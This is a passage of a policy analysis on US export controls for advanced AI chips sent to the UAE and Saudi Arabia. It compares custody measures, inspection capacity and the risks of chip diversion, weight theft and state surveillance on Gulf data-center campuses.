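Humain would also pass 400,000 H100-equivalents within two years if its chips arrived at an even pace. OpenAI and Oracle are due to run Stargate UAE, so it would make G42 a frontier developer only if G42 could use the machines for its own models.

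With 200,000 Blackwell chips at 40% utilization, a developer could perform about 1.4 × 10^27 operations in ninety days, more than the largest American training runs of 2025 used. To do this, G42 would have to put all the chips on one well-connected site with about 470 MW of power and turn away other customers during the run.

The thresholds are out of date because they depended on what American companies were building. In May 2025 the largest AI data center belonged to xAI and reportedly had about 200,000 H100s. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 MW. At the power per chip of Humain's recent order, that is enough for about 400,000 Blackwells, or a million H100-equivalents. G42's two-year share would have made the world's largest cluster in 2025 but would be only half the size of today's largest. A fixed cap therefore becomes stricter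 every year relative to the frontier. The diffusion rule's limit for a trusted foreign company, 320,000 H100-equivalents by 2027, would probably have kept such a company about a year behind the frontier.

### From half a million chips to no published limit

American negotiators had already made large concessions before the July rule. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reports that an earlier proposal would have limited the UAE to 100,000 chips a year. The later limit of 500,000 gave G42 alone 100,000, and some critics complained that Washington had not asked for stronger security in return. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* describes the 500,000 limit and G42's 20% share as terms of the 2025 framework, though neither government has published them.

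The July rule has no such limit, and Just Security concluded that Emirati state-backed companies could buy millions of chips. A private cap may still apply, since BIS described the new access as consistent with the 2025 framework. But Congress would struggle to check whether anyone had exceeded it.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also promised in May 2025 that advanced data centers abroad would have to work with operators approved by the US government, and he named six American companies as examples (The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* quotes the promise in full). The July rule approves G42 and the Emirati armed forces as recipients in their own right and doesn't require an American company to run their machines.

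For now, construction limits G42 more than regulation does. The first 200 MW of the Emirati campus can hold about 86,000 Blackwell chips, or roughly 215,000 H100-equivalents, and that capacity is for Stargate's partners. Just Security cites an estimate that a 100 MW data center in the UAE took about 22 months to connect before the war. G42 could still buy chips faster than it can house them in the UAE and put some of them in data centers abroad.

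### Surveillance and military use

Some government uses of AI chips require far fewer of them than frontier training does. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy accept that tens of thousands would be enough for nuclear weapons modeling and sophisticated intelligence analysis. El Capitan, the American supercomputer that runs nuclear weapons simulations, has 44,000 AMD chips. G42's first license, for 35,000 newer chips, is already close to that number.

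Searching intercepted messages or summarizing reports on dissidents takes much less computing power. IFM's instructions show how to run the K2 Horizon flagship on one server with eight H200 chips, and no realistic cap on chips would keep a government from having one server. The weights are public, so a ministry could run the model on chips it bought years ago.

The evidence that Gulf governments misuse technology is serious but mostly general. Adamson writes that the UAE has a record of using technology to spy on its own citizens. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, add that both the UAE and Saudi Arabia have spied on Americans, and warn that AI could greatly strengthen their surveillance and cyber operations. Neither article describes either government using large AI models for surveillance or cyber operations. The closest documented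 case, in which three Americans hacked for an Emirati company and reached a settlement in 2021, predates these models.

Officials mostly talk about administrative uses of AI in government. According to WAM, MBZUAI is training 80,000 federal employees to work with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. An agent that can process permit applications can also go through phone records, and both tasks would look much the same to an outsider observing the data center.

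Custody makes some difference here. If a ministry uses a closed model on a US-operated campus, the developer can set terms of use, watch for violations and close the account. If it runs an open model on its own machines, nobody outside the government can do any of this. In May 2025 Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and seven colleagues asked for human rights guardrails in the deals. The July rule contains none, and it loosens one control. Emirati government agencies can now use the Strategic Trade Authorization to receive some goods that BIS restricts for "crime control", a category meant largely to keep police and surveillance equipment from abusive governments.

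Gulf governments have their own reason to keep sensitive AI work away from American operators. A ministry's questions to an AI system show what it is planning for, and a national oil company's queries may reveal its trading strategy. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* points out that American courts can demand records of these queries from an American company even if the server is in Abu Dhabi. Gulf governments are therefore most likely to use host-operated machines for their most sensitive work, and Washington would see least of what runs there.

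### Limiting what the host controls

A cap on host-owned chips is the most direct measure against a Gulf frontier developer, but it needs a definition of ownership that fits these campuses. In 2025 Just Security discussed an arrangement in which G42 owned an entire cluster and American companies had the exclusive right to rent it. A cap based on legal ownership would count all those chips against G42, while one based on use would count none of them. It would make more sense to count the chips that the host could use for its own purposes without anyone else's consent. That would include nearly all the chips on a host-operated campus and far fewer on a US-operated one.

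A cap on deliveries to the UAE also doesn't cover chips that Emirati companies run elsewhere. Core42 is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 MW, EnterpriseAM reports, and the Emirati fund MGX is backing a 1.4 GW project in France with the developer Mistral. American courts have jurisdiction over the machines in New York, but those in France would come under French law.

**Splitting the chips among several companies** makes it harder to assemble one huge cluster. A government could still pool them, but Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think nationalizing and combining working data centers would be difficult. Splitting works only if the companies are really separate. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs G42 and oversees sovereign funds worth about $1.5 trillion, so dividing an allotment between G42 and another company in his portfolio would achieve little. Distance between data centers is a better obstacle.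 If the UAE spreads its later phases around the country to protect them from Iranian missiles, they will also be less suitable for training a single frontier model.

**Matching investment** is part of the existing deal, in which the UAE promised to invest as much in American AI infrastructure as it invests at home. This protects the American share of the world's computing power but doesn't limit the Gulf's own total. It may not add much in America either, since Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warn that investment pledges often include projects already under way. Just Security suggested a stricter version, in which each new batch of Gulf chips would depend on equal progress in building in the United States. Washington could also limit how much computing power American companies move abroad. Under the diffusion rule, a trusted American company could have put up to 7% of its computing power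 in any one country of the Gulf's group, so a company with two million H100-equivalents could have placed up to 140,000 of them in the UAE.

**Withholding later chips** works slowly. Suppose G42 has bought equal batches every year and each lasts four years. If Washington stopped all deliveries, G42 would still have three quarters of its chips after one year and half after two. The remaining chips would fall behind the frontier, which matters for training the best models but hardly at all for surveillance. Nvidia and the server makers could also stop supplying spare parts and software updates. That would raise the failure rate and leave security holes open, but it wouldn't shut the machines down.

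American developers can withdraw closed models much faster, by closing accounts or refusing to release encryption keys. This would hurt most in a country whose government and banks had built their services on those models. It would hurt less as K2 Horizon and its successors improve.

The July rule has made it harder to withhold chips from the UAE. When every order needed a license, BIS could delay a license without announcing a change of policy, as it still can with Humain. BIS now has to amend the regulation to stop deliveries to Emirati government agencies, though it can let G42's approval lapse in April 2027.

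### Should American computing move to the Gulf?

Supporters of the deals want the Gulf to become more capable, provided it does so on American technology. Sriram Krishnan, then the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, said the partnerships would "lock in the American tech stack" in the region. Supporters expect that once Gulf companies have written their software for Nvidia chips and moved their data to American clouds, Huawei will find it expensive to win them over. The campus would also give American companies a base close to many foreign customers. G42 says that nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 km of the UAE. The region has cheap energy and ample capital, and before the war it built data centers slightly faster than the United States.

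There is also a security argument for supplying the Gulf states with AI technology. An ally such as the UAE needs less American help if it can run its own intelligence analysis and air defense planning. Refusing it the technology might push it toward China, which is already its largest trading partner.

Emirati officials say they have chosen the American side. According to Adamson, the UAE's AI minister has said that the country must be "careful with who we work with", and senior officials have said privately that separating from China in AI is a fair exchange for American technology. Talal Al Kaissi, an executive at Core42, said G42 understood that American policymakers had to balance partnership against security. But Emirati leaders don't intend to remain only customers. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, wants to build a worldwide "intelligence grid" with 300 to 500 GW of data centers,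 compared with a world total that Adamson put at about 21 GW at the time. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati official, said in 2024 that the countries best able to navigate between Washington and Beijing get the most.

Opponents answer that the United States is giving up scarce chips and getting too little for them. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that once one American company uses cheap Gulf energy and capital, its competitors will feel they have to follow. Companies that can build in Abu Dhabi will also press less hard for faster permits and new power plants at home. If they need foreign energy, Canada, Australia, Norway and Finland are safer sources. The United States spent half a century trying to free itself from Middle Eastern oil, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy fear that it could become dependent on the region again, this time for computing.

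They also doubt that China could have taken America's place. When the deals were made, the first announced deployment of Huawei's AI chips outside China involved only 3,000 chips, in Malaysia. China still can't meet its own demand. The war has also weakened the commercial case. Just Security cites a model in which a data center in the UAE earns less than one in the United States, even with fairly mild assumptions of a six-month delay, 10% higher construction costs apart from the computers, and war insurance at 0.5% of the investment each year.

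Much of the disagreement is about who would depend on whom. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, quoted by EnterpriseAM, expects the Gulf to gain an autonomy that "no single external power can fully gatekeep". He means this as praise, but critics fear that same autonomy. He also sees a "lock-in effect" between the Gulf and the large American cloud companies, which would make a complete reversal in Washington unlikely even if the other party took control of Congress. If he is right, the lock-in that Krishnan promised also limits the United States, because cutting off a campus would hurt the American companies that use it.

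This is still mostly a future risk. The UAE was still finishing its first 200 MW in late 2026, when a single American site already had more than four times as much, and no American company would be crippled by losing its Emirati machines. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are also competing to build similar sites instead of bargaining together, which weakens both. The United States has the most bargaining power while most of the chips are still on order. In 2025 an unnamed American official told reporters that the world's most powerful training facility in 2029 might be in the UAE. If that happens, Washington will have less bargaining power because the Emiratis will already have the machines.

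## Which custody measures work against which risk

G42's permission to receive chips without a license expires in April 2027, and BIS could attach conditions to a renewal. Most of the measures BIS could require work against only some of the five risks.

### Eight measures and five channels

Each rating in the table is a judgment about how a Gulf campus with the measure compares with the same campus without it. "Closes" means the route no longer exists at that site while the measure is in force. "Raises the cost" covers anything from a nuisance to a serious obstacle.

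| Measure | Diversion of chips | Renting to Chinese developers | Theft of closed weights | Spread of know-how | Gulf capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US operator | Raises the cost: American courts can reach its managers and records | Raises the cost: BIS can demand the customer list | Raises the cost: the host's staff don't administer the machines | Raises the cost: the host's engineers get less practice | Raises the cost: the host needs consent to use the chips |
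| Named approved recipients | Raises the cost: a front company can't order directly | No effect: a tenant probably isn't an "end user" | No effect: the list covers goods, not models | No effect: engineers need no listing | Makes worse: the July list includes G42 and the armed forces |
| Inspection and location verification | Raises the cost: large losses come to light | No effect: a rented chip is where it should be | No effect: the original stays in place | No effect: there is nothing to count | No effect: the host may own the chips |
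| Tenant KYC and computing audits | Raises the cost: a missing chip does no billable work | Raises the cost: front companies and large runs are easier to spot | No effect: a thief needs no account | No effect: staff learn whoever the tenant is | No effect: the host's own use is legal |
| Encryption and limits on outgoing data | No effect: a diverted chip can run other software | Makes worse: encryption also hides a tenant's work | Raises the cost: copying becomes slow or difficult | No effect: recipes are small, and judgment is in people's heads | Raises the cost: the developer can withhold its keys |
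| No closed weights on site | No effect: the chips are worth the same | No effect: Chinese tenants bring their own models | Closes: there is nothing to copy | No effect: serving a model teaches little about training one | Makes worse: the host turns to models nobody can withdraw |
| Staff vetting | Raises the cost: removing racks takes insiders | No effect: the tenant's engineers work elsewhere | Raises the cost: planting a technician is harder | Raises the cost: undeclared ties may come to light | No effect: loyal local staff pass |
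| Cap on host-owned chips | Raises the cost: the host has fewer chips in its sole custody | No effect: tenants can rent from other owners | No effect: about ten GPUs can run a stolen model | Raises the cost: the host gets less practice on very large clusters | Raises the cost: frontier training slows, though surveillance doesn't |

Keeping closed weights off the site is the only measure that completely blocks a leak route, because nobody can then steal them there. A US operator reduces all five risks but eliminates none. Inspection, which gets most of the attention in Washington, addresses only diversion, although a cap on host-owned chips would also require somebody to count them.

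The effect of an approved list depends on who is on it. A list of only American companies would not have added to what the host controls.

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections, requests to return chips and reply-time checks as highly effective, and audits of computing use as moderately effective. Their ratings, which also rest on judgment, measure how reliably each method detects a violation. Detection may come too late to stop a violation, so even a very good check only makes violations less worthwhile.

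### Measures that work against each other

The ratings for a US operator assume that the same models would be on the site whoever ran it. But American developers are probably more willing to place closed weights with Microsoft or Oracle than with a Gulf company, though xAI's plans with Humain suggest there are exceptions. A US operator also brings its own engineers, manuals and diagnostic software. So while the US government can demand the operator's customer list in court, the host country has valuable models on its territory that it could steal and skilled staff it could hire.

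American policy once favored this exchange. In January 2025, as part of the diffusion rule, BIS added guidelines for approved data centers to the export regulations. According to CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, an approved company could keep the weights of an advanced closed model outside the United States and its close allies only if a company from one of those countries owned or operated the facility.

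A host-operated campus without American models has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Thieves can't steal GPT-5.6 there because the model was never on its machines. But the host company decides which tenants to accept and keeps the only records of what they do. A ministry that can't use an American model on site can run K2 Horizon instead, and no foreign developer can close the ministry's account.

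Encryption protects both an American developer's weights and a Chinese tenant's program, so the operator can't see what a tenant is training. An auditor can still see chip use, power draw and network traffic. Ansari reports that software using such signals identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested it on tenants who try to disguise their work.

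Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose a site runs 1,000 large jobs a year, of which ten are undeclared training, and the software classifies both kinds correctly 95% of the time. It would catch nine or ten of the undeclared runs but also flag about 50 legitimate jobs, so roughly five out of six alarms would be false. An auditor could probably follow up 60 alarms a year if the operator helped question the tenants.

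Meters built into the chips would make auditors less dependent on the operator's records. Ansari cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. AI chips last three to five years, so operators will probably retire the ones now arriving in the Gulf before the meters are common.

A cap on host-owned chips may bring more closed weights into the country, because an Emirati ministry that can't get enough time on G42's machines will probably turn to an American cloud nearby. Washington might accept a greater risk of the weights being stolen in return for less host control, but it should expect both effects.

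### Three campuses

The table shows how much of each risk remains on three kinds of campus, assuming that the operator takes the measures available to it.

| Channel | US cloud serving closed models | G42 or Humain renting to outside customers | US developer training a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Small after installation | Moderate, because the host keeps the inventory | Small after installation |
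| Renting | Small or disguised tenants | Large | Very small if the developer uses the whole site |
| Theft of weights | Large, mainly from the host state | Depends on the tenants' models | Largest |
| Know-how | Small | Moderate, mostly cluster skills | Large |
| Gulf capability | Small, because the host is a customer | Large | Small while the developer stays |

These measures work best for **a US cloud serving closed models**. The operator can screen tenants, keep its staff from accessing the weights and restrict outgoing data. Theft by the host state, or by someone it helps, remains possible.

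The January 2025 guidelines tried to reduce this risk. If somebody could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For a 2.8-terabyte model, the dividing line is:

22.4 trillion bits ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 1.4 million bits per second

A text service reaches that rate at about 44,000 tokens a second, so any busy service would have needed the stricter interface. The guidelines also required a patrol or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time and banned windows in the server area. These precautions work against burglars but do much less against police who arrive with a government order.

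**When G42 or Humain runs a site and rents to outside customers**, the company that earns the rent is also responsible for controlling the tenants. It can also keep chips for its own models when a contract ends.

Such a site may still hold American weights. If Adobe or Luma runs a closed model on Humain's machines, the model's full weights have to be there. These models may interest a foreign intelligence service less than OpenAI's, but losing one could hurt a startup like Luma more than a similar loss would hurt OpenAI.

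BIS could refuse Humain's next license unless outside auditors get access to the cluster software. It has no such opportunity with G42 before April.

**A US developer training a new model** in the Gulf would expose the most valuable assets. No announced project clearly involves this, though xAI could use its planned site with Humain for training. The machines would hold the developer's newest weights before release and checkpoints from throughout the run. The developer could not limit the damage from a leak by sending only older models, as it could at a site that serves users.

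During training, the developer could at least restrict outgoing data more tightly, because no users would be waiting for answers. It could allow only enough traffic for its engineers to monitor the run, then carry the finished weights out on encrypted disks under its own guard. That wouldn't protect the training recipe, which is small enough to leak over almost any connection. If the researchers stay in California and log in remotely, local staff learn less from them, but the code is still on the machines in the Gulf.

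The January 2025 guidelines barred approved companies from training advanced closed models outside the United States and its close allies without permission from BIS. They did allow fine-tuning of up to a quarter of the original training operations. The ban began at 10^26 operations, which the first 200 MW of the Emirati campus could reach quickly. With 86,000 Blackwell chips at 40% utilization, the run would take:

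10^26 ÷ (2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,000) ≈ 1.3 million seconds, or 15 days

No published rule now appears to stop an American developer from doing this in Abu Dhabi.

### The 2024 program and the July list

BIS created the Data Center Validated End User program in October 2024 for countries where AI chips needed a license. Once BIS approved a company's data center, the company could receive chips there without a license for each shipment. The July 2026 list offers much the same convenience with far fewer published duties. The table compares that list with the original program, as described in the Federal Register (2024).

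| | 2024 program | July 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| What BIS approves | Specific data centers | Companies and agencies, with no site named |
| Security | Plans for physical security, cybersecurity, staff access and incidents | No published duty |
| Customers | A list of current and potential customers before approval | No published duty |
| Inspection | Agreement to on-site reviews by US officials | No published duty |
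| Reports | Every six months, on chips in stock, how the company uses them and what each customer uses | No published duty |
| Moving chips within the country | Only to another approved site of the same company | License-free between approved recipients |
| Host government | Assurances of safe and secure use | An unpublished bilateral framework |
| End of approval | BIS may suspend or revoke it | April 2027 for G42 and Core42; no date for the others |

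The 2024 program would have addressed more channels. Its inventory reports are relevant to diversion, and its customer reports are relevant to renting. BIS could also forbid an approved company from supplying computing power above a set limit to countries of concern. Two years later, the November 2026 rule imposed such a limit generally.

But the program was optional, since companies could still apply for ordinary licenses. BIS expected the rule to lead to only about ten applications, and it is unclear whether BIS ever approved a data center under the program. The program therefore shows what BIS once thought reasonable to require, but it is weak evidence of how well such requirements work.

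The program also had a gap, because an approved company was no longer bound by the conditions attached to a chip if that chip later stopped needing a license. If G42 had received its chips under the program, the July waiver would have released it from those conditions. If G42's November 2025 license works the same way, the security requirements for the chips already delivered may have lapsed too.

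The January 2025 guidelines made the program much stricter. Companies had to report thefts in transit within 30 days, account for chips that failed or went missing, and dispose of old ones in a way that others could verify. They had to plan for an attempted seizure of the chips and deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for China's government, its military or a blacklisted company. Unusually, the guidelines also protected know-how by requiring companies to treat private training techniques as highly confidential.

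The guidelines were still in the regulations in August 2026, though BIS had stopped enforcing the diffusion rule long before. BIS ended the whole data center program that November.

The July list saves buyers little paperwork. In the Federal Register, BIS estimates that the UAE rule will mean about 50 fewer license applications a year, saving 25 hours and $950. An approved company probably benefits far more from speed and certainty, because it no longer has to wait for a decision before each order. But BIS loses the chance to set conditions on orders that no longer need an application.

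Defenders of the list can argue that American companies already have strong reasons to protect their own models. This is a good argument for leaving OpenAI to protect its own weights, but it is much weaker for G42's tenants, because G42 earns money from renting to them.

### Published duties and private assurances

Anyone can read which recipients BIS has approved, when G42's approval ends, and which users and uses remain prohibited. The requirement to get a license for large Chinese tenants is also public. But most of the measures that would protect an individual site have been described publicly only in general terms.

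The assurances from the Commerce Department, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sacks may all be accurate, but an outsider can't tell whether American officials are allowed to enter a site without notice or how often G42 has to report its tenants.

BIS could publish the general inspection and reporting duties for the current arrangements, as it did for the 2024 program, without revealing guard schedules or network diagrams. Those details should stay secret, especially for sites that Iran has threatened. Even under the 2024 program, the exact conditions for each site would have been in a letter to the company.

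### What BIS can check

BIS is small for this job. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, found that BIS's funded positions grew from 403 in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024. Congress gave BIS $235 million for 2026, and BIS has requested $450 million for 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The 35,000 chips in G42's first license would cost about $1.2 billion at the price of the older chips in the Earthmade case, about five times BIS's 2026 budget.

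The Bureau of Industry and Security may not get everything it has asked for. In its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), it planned to spend $239 million on defense-related activities alone, slightly more than Congress later approved for the whole agency.

BIS probably has enough staff to count chips. If an inspector needs five minutes to switch on and verify each chip, checking a sample of 300 takes 25 hours and gives a 95% chance of detecting a 1% loss. Four visits a year to each of twenty sites would take 2,000 hours, or about one full-time job, excluding travel and reports. To detect a 0.1% loss with the same confidence, BIS would need about ten people. The 2027 request would increase its export control officers abroad from 25 to more than 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. Some of them could do this work if BIS sent them to the Gulf.

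But inspectors can only count chips at sites they know about. Avellar and Grunewald note that international nuclear inspectors relied heavily on checks of individual facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program before the early 1990s. The inspectors later began to consider a much wider range of information about each country. BIS could similarly compare chip shipments with electricity use. If G42 received its reported 100,000 chips in a year, and each drew as much power as the chips in Humain's recent order, they would need roughly 230 MW. If G42's known sites could supply only 100 MW, BIS would have to ask whether the remaining chips were in storage, abroad or at a site G42 had not mentioned.

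Checking tenants takes different skills, because someone has to trace ownership through several countries and compare the operator's records with what the machines did. The 2027 request includes 57 enforcement analysts and 38 engineers, but the engineers are meant to serve as expert witnesses in prosecutions, so they may have little time to read cluster records in Riyadh.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the existing investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the November rule has since added license requirements for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Gulf inspections will have to compete with this new work for investigators'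 time.

BIS could also give inspections lower priority because of how it justifies its budget. Commerce Secretary Lutnick argued that new enforcement agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). BIS penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But a routine inspection in Abu Dhabi that finds every chip in place brings in no fines, even if the prospect of that inspection kept the chips there.

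More staff would not help if the department failed to act on what they found. Some former officials allege that under Lutnick it did not act on evidence of chip smuggling, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. The department has also been engaging less with industry, according to *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026). That is a poor fit for a system in which exporters and cloud companies do most of the checking.

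BIS gets even less information about stolen weights and know-how. No published rule for Gulf sites appears to require a developer to report a stolen model, and an engineer who resigns doesn't have to tell BIS where he is going.
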